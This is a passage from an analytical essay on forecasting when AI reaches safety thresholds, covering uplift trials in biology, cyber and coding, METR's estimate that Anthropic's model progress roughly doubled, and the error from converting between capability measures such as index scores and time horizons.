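None of them would make a good trigger for a cyber or biological threshold. Priced tasks could be useful for a threshold on automated AI research, because Anthropic's refers to replacing its research staff "at a competitive cost". Testing for this requires measuring both the price and the quality of the AI's work. But researchers would need to collect and price AI research tasks, because the Remote Labor Index and GDPval don't focus on them.

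Preparing for job losses is a better use of the unit. A government that needs 18 months to expand retraining and unemployment support will start too late if it waits for a clear rise in unemployment. It could begin when scores on priced tasks pass a set level, then use hiring data to decide where the money should go. Scores on the Remote Labor Index reach 90% in about nine months on the faster of the two extrapolations, which is half the time this government needs. A 90% score wouldn't mean that 90% of remote jobs were about to disappear, because the index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and leaves out projects that require teamwork or contact with clients.

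Revenue forecasts help in judging how much developers can spend on chips and staff for the next model, and how much they would lose by pausing. In the earlier example, a missed crossing was 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the decision-maker acted at any probability above 5%. If the developer's sales grow until a needless pause would cost it four times as much, then by its own calculation it would pause only above 17%, even though the danger to everyone else hasn't changed. A regulator who expects such growth has a reason to take over the decision before that growth happens.

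## Forecasting the results of uplift studies

Revenue and priced tasks measure the value of the work AI does. Many safety thresholds instead concern uplift, which researchers can state as a difference or as a ratio. If 10% of people complete a task without AI and 20% complete it with AI, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of two.

The difference between two success rates and their ratio can rank risks differently. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate and adds 20 successes per 1,000 attempts, while a rise from 40% to 60% multiplies the rate by 1.5 and adds 200. A forecast that AI will double a success rate therefore needs to include the starting rate.

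### How a trial measures uplift

Nobody can do a task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers compare groups. They recruit people who resemble those the threshold describes, such as science graduates with no laboratory experience, and randomly choose who gets the AI. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in skill and motivation, so a difference in their results probably comes from the AI. If people chose for themselves, the most skilled might pick the AI and make it look more helpful than it is.

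The researchers also decide in advance what the comparison group may use, what counts as success and how they will analyse the results. A comparison group with a search engine and textbooks will do better than one with nothing, which makes the measured uplift smaller. Graders shouldn't know who had the AI. The analysis should also keep everyone in their original group, even people who were given the AI and ignored it, because dropping them would leave only the keenest users in the AI group.

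Small trials often miss real effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, which statisticians call 80% power, a trial at the usual 5% significance level needs roughly:

people per group = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
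| 10% | 50% | 17 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

The last three rows all show a doubling of the success rate, but the number of participants needed grows quickly as success gets rarer. Dangerous tasks are usually hard for novices, so safety trials tend to need larger groups. If two groups of 430 people each spent a 40-hour week per person on a task, the trial would take 34,400 hours of participants' time. That is more than 13 times the total for all the human attempts in METR's original time-horizon study.

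### Developers who felt faster

Researchers can reduce the cost of an uplift study by having each person do many tasks and randomly choosing the tasks on which AI is allowed. Each participant serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between people matter less. METR's 2025 trial used this design with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from open-source software they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

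Kwa (2026) attributes part of this misjudgement to inexperience with AI. The trial also measured only one kind of work, done with early-2025 models, so it was not a good basis for predicting how later models would affect other programmers.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these models probably speed developers up, but that the trial can no longer measure by how much. Returning developers finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. Some developers had refused to join or had withheld some tasks because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it.

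Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so the true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

Many developers now also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task misleading. Three tasks that would take four hours each if done one after another might take six hours each when agents work on them in parallel. Each task looks 50% slower, although the developer finishes all three in six hours instead of 12.

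Both problems get worse as AI improves. The people who benefit most are the least willing to join a comparison group, so studies can underestimate uplift just as it approaches a threshold.

### Trials of dangerous skills

AI developers have run trials to test whether their models would help someone make a biological weapon. In 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. The accuracy of their answers, graded out of ten, was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

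A later trial at Anthropic contributed to a decision about safeguards. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of five would add significant risk.

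The result was below 2.8, but each average had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. True averages of 20% and 65%, well within those margins, would have given a factor of 3.25. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they were necessary. The trial was too small to settle the question, but it was enough to apply a rule that calls for caution when the result is unclear.

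Someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) therefore tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on a series of tasks that represent part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

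The trial is the strongest evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in the lab, but it is much weaker evidence that they had no effect. With groups of that size and so few successes, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate in the comparison group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so it includes a near doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

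In 2024, Meta ran a trial to measure uplift in cyberattacks with 62 employees, half of them security experts. Each person attempted one hacking exercise using only the internet, then a similar one using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta found no significant uplift. Because the AI exercise always came second, practice or tiredness could have affected the result. Randomising the order would have prevented this.

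Cyber uplift is also becoming harder to define. When a model can carry out most of an attack itself, an uplift trial measures little more than whether the participant lets it do so. OpenAI's cyber thresholds therefore describe what the model can do, and testing the model alone is cheaper than running a trial and more relevant to those thresholds.

### Measuring the acceleration of a whole company

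AI can also speed up an entire organisation. Researchers have no identical Anthropic without AI, so they have to compare the company with its own past. Other changes over the same period could therefore explain some or all of any speedup they find.

METR made such a comparison between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models itself.

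METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team wasn't unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the method, for example by changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

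Including other companies' models in the calculation lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative. The redactions covered intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic made them because it thought the information could help other developers go faster. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

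Some of the process is public. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety work. These disclosures help readers decide how far to trust METR, but they can't replace the missing data.

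### Faster researchers and faster progress

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number than METR. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also don't measure the pace of AI progress, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for computing power to run them.

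Kwa estimated the effect on researchers from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time that went on coding. The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, because researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful:

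| How code and other work combine | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Intermediate case | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Each can replace the other | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, ten of the developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1. Researchers may also be writing low-value code that they wouldn't have written before. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

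Kwa then converts researcher uplift into research acceleration using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic's researchers could therefore have been working at well over twice their old speed when the company correctly reported that it hadn't reached its threshold of twofold acceleration.

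Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction and gets a much higher figure for labour. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from the premise that AI progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. Anthropic's example assumes a threefold yearly gain from each, or ninefold combined, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold yearly gain. If compute still contributes a threefold gain, algorithms have to contribute a 27-fold gain, which is three times their old pace on a logarithmic scale.

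Second, Cotra argues that finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that it requires four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she thinks the uplift may need to be about tenfold after several months of fast progress.

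This is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. In the formula Kwa uses, an uplift of 12 would make research almost four times as fast, about double METR's estimate. The same poll result can therefore fit a twofold or a fourfold acceleration, depending on the model used to convert it. Forecasters should specify whether they are predicting the speed of researchers, of research or of overall AI progress.

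### Did reinforcement learning cause the speed-up?

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace, AI assistance may not be the cause. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning in late 2025 that OpenAI got in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough at the time. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of that gain, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they did before 2024. Instead, each company appears to have sped up once, by a factor of about two.

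METR agrees that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one of the researchers it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. But METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. One researcher told the team that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more. The scores of unreleased models also make a lasting change in pace more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), points out that the public models alone would fit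 a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived.

None of this public evidence rules out nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 was also a lasting change in pace, not a jump, and reinforcement learning could have produced it without faster growth in total training compute. METR's main reasons for crediting AI are redacted. An outside forecaster should probably give some weight both to this plausible alternative and to the judgement of people who saw more evidence.

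Other explanations combine a one-off jump with faster progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, matches the scores quite well. At 1.9 times the old pace, the index rises by about 29 points a year. A one-off jump of about 4 points plus a steady rise of 25 points a year would give the same total in the first year. In the second year, the two forecasts would differ by 4 points, and only the steady 29-point rise would be near Anthropic's twofold threshold.

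Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks some of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, not from more research effort. Even so, he now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before. A twofold speed-up from extra labour would also show that a shortage of computing power hasn't yet held research back, although it could later.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic's pace rose because of a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, it should stay near the new level or fall as the gain runs out. If AI assistance is the main cause, each better model should raise the pace further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Scores from Anthropic's next few models will help distinguish the explanations, especially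 if the company includes models it doesn't release.

### A relevant unit that is hard to measure

Uplift is the unit closest to what most thresholds describe. A trial with novices is directly relevant to a threshold about helping novices, as is an estimate of acceleration to one about the pace of progress. The match is imperfect, because biology trials must substitute safe tasks for dangerous ones, and a volunteer with a few weeks to spare may not behave like a determined attacker.

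Uplift can saturate when too many people succeed without AI. If 40% of the comparison group succeed, AI can't raise success by more than a factor of 2.5, so researchers need tasks that few people can do without it. Comparison groups will also become harder to recruit. As AI becomes part of search engines and ordinary software, researchers will struggle to find people who work without it, as METR did with developers. A threshold that compares a model with the tools of 2021 will then depend on old data or on guesses about what people could do with those tools.

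A company can also influence the result without falsifying anything. It could run a trial with 20 people per group and report no significant uplift. If the true success rates were 10% and 20%, the trial would miss the difference about 85% of the time. A company could also give participants little training with the model, or choose a comparison group with very good resources. Readers can guard against this by checking whether the confidence interval excludes the uplift that the threshold describes, instead of relying on the verdict.

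The most serious weakness of uplift studies is how long they take. The laboratory study tested novices between June and August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than tripled in the six months between the end of testing and publication, so the results described models that were already far behind the best.

Estimates of acceleration can also arrive late. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although it agreed that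 the risk of catastrophe from them was low. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress in the almost four months between 15 July and the review.

Anthropic has since stated in its stock-market filing that it may "imminently" meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. They disagree very little about the data, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values both below and above two. The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic's policy compares progress with the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, while Brinsa reports that METR's baseline period may have been unusually slow for the company. If the proper baseline were 20% faster, a factor of 1.9 would become about 1.6.

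There are too few comparable results to extrapolate a trend. The biology trials used different people, tasks and measures of success, so their factors of 2.5 and 0.8 don't show that uplift fell between Opus 4 and the laboratory study. Forecasts of acceleration also have little data behind them. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 in September, when it released Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, METR estimated a speed-up of 2. These figures come from different methods, so they can't establish how fast the speed-up is growing.

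### Forecasting the result of a planned trial

A forecaster who has no trend to extrapolate can still predict the result of a particular study before it is out. The researchers have already fixed the model, the participants, the task and the measure of success, so it is easy to check whether the forecast was right. Decision-makers can use the predictions while they wait for the result, and can learn afterwards which forecasters to trust.

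Forecasters need to separate the true effect from the trial's reported result. Suppose someone is certain that a model raises success from 10% to 20%, and the trial has 50 people in each group. The reported difference could easily be anywhere from 4 points worse with AI to 24 points better, and the chance of a statistically significant result is only about 30%. Someone who is sure that the model doubles the success rate could therefore give a low probability of finding significant uplift. It is better to ask forecasters for the reported success rate in each group, or for the true effect and their uncertainty about it.

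### Repeating trials with each new model

Small trials on every major model would provide more recent evidence than one large trial every few years. Researchers could reuse tasks and recruitment rules and pool the results. But measuring a change in uplift takes even more people than measuring uplift. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, 20% with an older model and 30% with a newer one. Two separate trials, each with its own comparison group, would need about 430 people in each of the four groups to detect that uplift had grown from 10 to 20 percentage points.

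A direct comparison between the old and new models would need only two groups of about 290. It would also avoid asking anyone to work without AI, the requirement that made METR's second developer trial unreliable. Companies could use the same design on their own research by randomly giving some projects the newest internal model and others the previous one. This would measure how much each new model adds, and results from several models could help settle whether AI assistance is causing Anthropic's acceleration. To estimate the total uplift over having no AI, researchers would have to multiply the gains from successive models, which would also compound the errors.

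### Using logs and staff surveys between trials

Companies already record how their employees use AI, and these records are available within days. METR has explored using AI to analyse transcripts of coding agents' work and estimate how much time the agents save. Such records have no comparison group, so someone has to guess how long each task would have taken without AI and whether anyone would have done it.

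Kwa recommends measuring the total amount of code that people produce instead of the speed-up on each piece of coding. In his model, a 23-fold and a 4.8-fold speed-up in coding correspond to almost the same uplift, so the speed-up alone is a poor measure of uplift. Records of how researchers divide their time would narrow the estimate further, and Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups could build time-tracking software to collect them. They consider staff surveys one of the most straightforward measures for companies to start with, and randomised trials much more work.

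Surveys are easy to run but can be badly wrong. In March 2026, the median Anthropic employee estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions this figure and suggests interviewing employees who have thought carefully about the question, even if they aren't a representative sample. These employees could account for low-value tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy.

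In May, METR (2026) criticised how Anthropic had used an earlier survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing of the questions could have affected the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

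Dividing survey answers by a fixed amount wouldn't remove the bias. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Applying that correction to the Slack polls would turn 12 into 8, but nobody knows whether Anthropic's researchers in 2026 misjudge their speed the way open-source developers did in 2025.

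If the bias stays roughly constant, though, changes in the answers are still informative. A company could ask the same employees the same questions every month and run a more careful study when reported uplift has risen by a set amount, such as 50%, since the last such study. Anthropic's published figures can't be used this way yet. The fourfold figure from March and the twelvefold figure from October came from different questions, and employees answered the October question by reacting with emoji.

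## Converting a forecast from one unit to another

Most of the quantities that safety thresholds describe, including uplift, have been measured too few times to form a trend. Forecasters can instead extend a long trend in a capability index or time horizon and convert the result, for instance from an index score to a time horizon, and from there to the work of a company's researchers. Each conversion adds error, sometimes more than the original forecast contained.

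### Building a link

To convert between two units, a forecaster collects models that researchers have measured in both and fits a formula that predicts one measurement from the other. The forecaster then tests the formula on models left out of the fit, preferably ones released later, and includes the typical size of the error in the forecast's uncertainty.

Ho and colleagues linked their ability score to METR's time horizons in this way. They fitted the formula to a random 60% or so of the models that had both readings, and kept the rest to check it:

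horizon in minutes = *e*^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

*C* is the ability score, and each extra tenth of a point multiplies the horizon by about 1.45. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually accounted for less, with a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data and 75% for GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less well than guessing the average horizon every time. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon, so a forecaster who tried every benchmark and kept the best might be choosing one that fit well by chance.

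The formula gives these horizons for four models in the paper:

| Model | Ability score | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement, original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

All four are within a factor of about 1.5, but some of these models may have been used in the fit, so later models are a better test. Opus 4.6 scored 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which corresponds to an ability score of about 2.86 and a predicted horizon of 6.5 hours. That is within the wide interval around METR's estimate of 12 hours. For GPT-6 Astra's index score of 169, the formula gives 57 hours, about twice the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported for the best public models in November, although METR doesn't test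 every model. A factor of two in either direction therefore seems a fair allowance for this link.

Ho and colleagues also converted their forecast for October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting the slowest and fastest growth in ability into the formula that converts ability scores to horizons reproduces both ends of the interval, so the interval appears to leave out any error in the link between score and horizon. That error could be large, because 17 weeks is about a thousand times GPT-5's horizon. Rounding the score also matters, since the formula gives 11 weeks for a score of 4.4 and 17 weeks for 4.5.

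These weeks also appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours. A reader who assumed 40-hour working weeks would understate the forecast by a factor of 4.2, equivalent to more than seven months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

The strong correlation should be interpreted cautiously, because an index may predict METR's horizons well simply because both are essentially ability scores. When *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* calculated an ability score from METR's task results and rescaled it, the scores were almost identical to the horizons from METR's type of curve. Converting ability into human hours is a separate step, and it works only if the time a task takes people predicts how hard AI finds it. It generally does for METR's software tasks, but the paper cites other research that found only a weak relationship for video understanding and for a broad range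 of paid work. The paper also warns that tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the pattern of shorter ones.

### Too few systems with both measurements

Many conversions are impossible to build because hardly any systems have values in both units. Of the 62 systems in Costa's August 2026 audit, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate.

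Anyone converting a legal compute threshold into a time horizon therefore has only seven data points. These may not be typical, because outsiders' ability to estimate a system's compute depends on what its developer discloses.

The audit also relied heavily on METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's tasks favour certain models, every link that uses its horizons will have the same bias, and comparing those links with each other won't reveal it.

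### Linking two versions of a test

A forecaster also needs a link when testers replace one version of a test with another. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and Time Horizon 1.1, and fitted this line:

log₂(new horizon) = *a* + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

If the slope were 1, the new tasks would multiply every horizon by the same amount and the doubling time would stay the same. At 1.206, each doubling on the old tasks becomes a 2.3-fold rise on the new ones. A doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months, although the models haven't changed. The difference builds up over a long extrapolation, as the table shows for Costa's estimate and the two ends of its 95% confidence interval:

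| Growth on the old tasks | New tasks, slope 1.021 | New tasks, slope 1.206 | New tasks, slope 1.390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 16 times | 25 times |
| 100 times | 110 times | 258 times | 603 times |

Someone who correctly predicted hundredfold growth on the old tasks could therefore appear wrong by a factor of 2.6 on the new ones.

Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, and Costa estimates that testers would need about 31 models to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%. The calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, but random errors in them would usually make the slope look smaller than it is.

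For percentage scores, the slope also depends on whether the scores are compared in percentage points or log odds. Costa compared six models' results on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 in log odds, so the new test looks like the old one made uniformly harder. In percentage points it was 1.312, so differences between models look almost a third larger on the new test. Testers can make these conversions more reliable by running both versions on the same models, weak and strong, before they retire the old one.

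### Combining the errors

Consider a forecaster who starts with an index score and makes three conversions. The link between METR's two task sets might be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the link from the index to a time horizon by 2, and the link from that horizon to a company's own research tasks by 3. Because these errors multiply, the forecaster combines their logarithms:

combined error = *e*^√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 3.9

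A factor of 3.9 is about two doublings, or seven months if horizons double every 3.6 months. A central forecast of September 2028 would then have a range of February 2028 to April 2029.

The least certain link contributes most to the combined error. Eliminating the factor of 1.5 would only reduce the combined error to 3.7, whereas cutting the factor of 3 to 2 would reduce it to 2.9. A decision-maker who can fund one more study should probably choose one on the link to real research work.

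The calculation assumes that the three errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, and that each factor describes the same level of confidence. If all the links were wrong in the same direction, perhaps because they rely on the same METR tasks, the errors would multiply to a factor of 9, or 11 months.

Consistent errors also affect a forecast more than random ones. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in METR's human times, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%, far less than the 2.3-fold shift that a consistent error could cause. If models' horizons on real work are always a tenth of their benchmark horizons, the forecaster has to divide by ten before applying the factor of 3, which covers only the uncertainty about that correction.

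All of these are errors in the level of ability, and they move the forecast date by the same number of months however far away the threshold is. An error in the growth rate gets worse with distance:

| Threshold compared with today's level | Forecast at a 3.6-month doubling time | Shift from a 3.9-fold error in level | Delay if the doubling time is really 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months | 7 months | 3 months |
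| 32 times | 18 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 1,000 times | 36 months | 7 months | 14 months |

Beyond about five doublings, an error in the growth rate does more harm than an error in the level. It is also harder to notice, because one good measurement can reveal a wrong level, but telling a 3.6-month doubling time from a five-month one takes a series of measurements. An error in the slope of a link has the same effect as an error in the growth rate, because the slope changes how fast the converted quantity grows.

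### Benchmark hours and working hours

In November 2026, Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from index scores with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, these gaps equal 18 and 19 months of progress, more than twice the seven months in the example above.

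Naam also gives larger ratios. For the best model on 1 September, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. But METR's later measurement of 27 hours was for 50% success. If an 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, as in METR's earlier data, the measured equivalent is 5.4 hours. Much of the 133-fold gap would then come from the extrapolation rather than from the comparison with a workplace.

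The 33-fold gap is a fairer test because Naam matched the extrapolation to the models in the companies' data. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours, close to the 5.4 hours implied by METR's measurement.

Naam's figures for OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for tasks that agents completed without human help. The last two rows of this table are a rough calculation from those rates, using METR's type of curve:

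| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are unreliable because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, though October's 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, much less than 33 times. OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while its 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam argues that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the success rate.

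Impossible tasks could explain why the gap is wider at 80%, an objection Naam discusses. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as making a bad idea work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a typical METR curve, the impossible tasks would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter.

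The remaining gap may partly reflect whose hours each organisation counts, since METR counts a newcomer's. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers, as in the earlier comparison, 27 hours for a newcomer might be 1.5 to 5.4 hours for someone who knows the code. OpenAI's 2.2 hours is within that range. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, the two 50% horizons might hardly differ.

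OpenAI's method could also make its figures too high or too low. In an earlier report in the same series, from September, OpenAI explains that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and that the results excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks were harder than the rest, the success rates are too high. But over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so counting assisted work would raise the rates considerably. That helps to explain how OpenAI could also announce an automated "research intern" that works under human direction and handles some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

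The Rundown AI adds that, between March and October, researchers changed which tasks they gave agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two tasks, and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 50%, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

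Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that people are still involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated. That finding is consistent with a short workplace horizon but doesn't confirm Naam's figure, because there is no simple formula for converting a horizon into acceleration. METR says that researchers would first have to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automated work, since a more capable AI may fail in ways that take people longer to fix.

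Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so this percentage can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates for unassisted work.

For a threshold about replacing research staff, success on a company's own tasks is more relevant than success on METR's. A 50% horizon of 40 hours is about two months away on METR's tasks, but on OpenAI's own tasks, going from 2.2 hours to 40 would take 21 months at the five-month doubling time. The OpenAI estimate is based on two measurements and a changing mix of tasks, so it could easily be wrong by many months. Still, a planner who used only the METR estimate would be treating 40 hours of a newcomer's work as equal to 40 hours of an experienced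 researcher's.

### A virology test and the risk behind it

Thresholds for biological weapons are even harder to link to a test, because researchers can't measure the final harm in an experiment. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the link, along with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

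Most of the forecasters expected models to take years to reach that level, typically until after 2030. Testing soon suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. The forecast date for the test was therefore badly wrong, but we can't infer from this whether the fivefold increase in risk was wrong too.

An early result like this may mean that AI improved faster than the forecasters expected, in which case the dangerous ability is probably closer too. It may instead mean that the test was easier for AI than they thought, in which case passing it is weaker evidence of danger. To tell these apart, a forecaster can look at the same people's predictions for other tests. If models beat most of those predictions too, fast progress is the more likely explanation.

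The 1.5% also applies to the situation the specialists had in mind when they answered. A specialist who expected models to pass in the 2030s may have imagined that models would by then be much better at guiding a novice through laboratory work. The laboratory trial that began two months after o3's release found no large benefit for novices, though it couldn't rule out a near doubling of their success rate.

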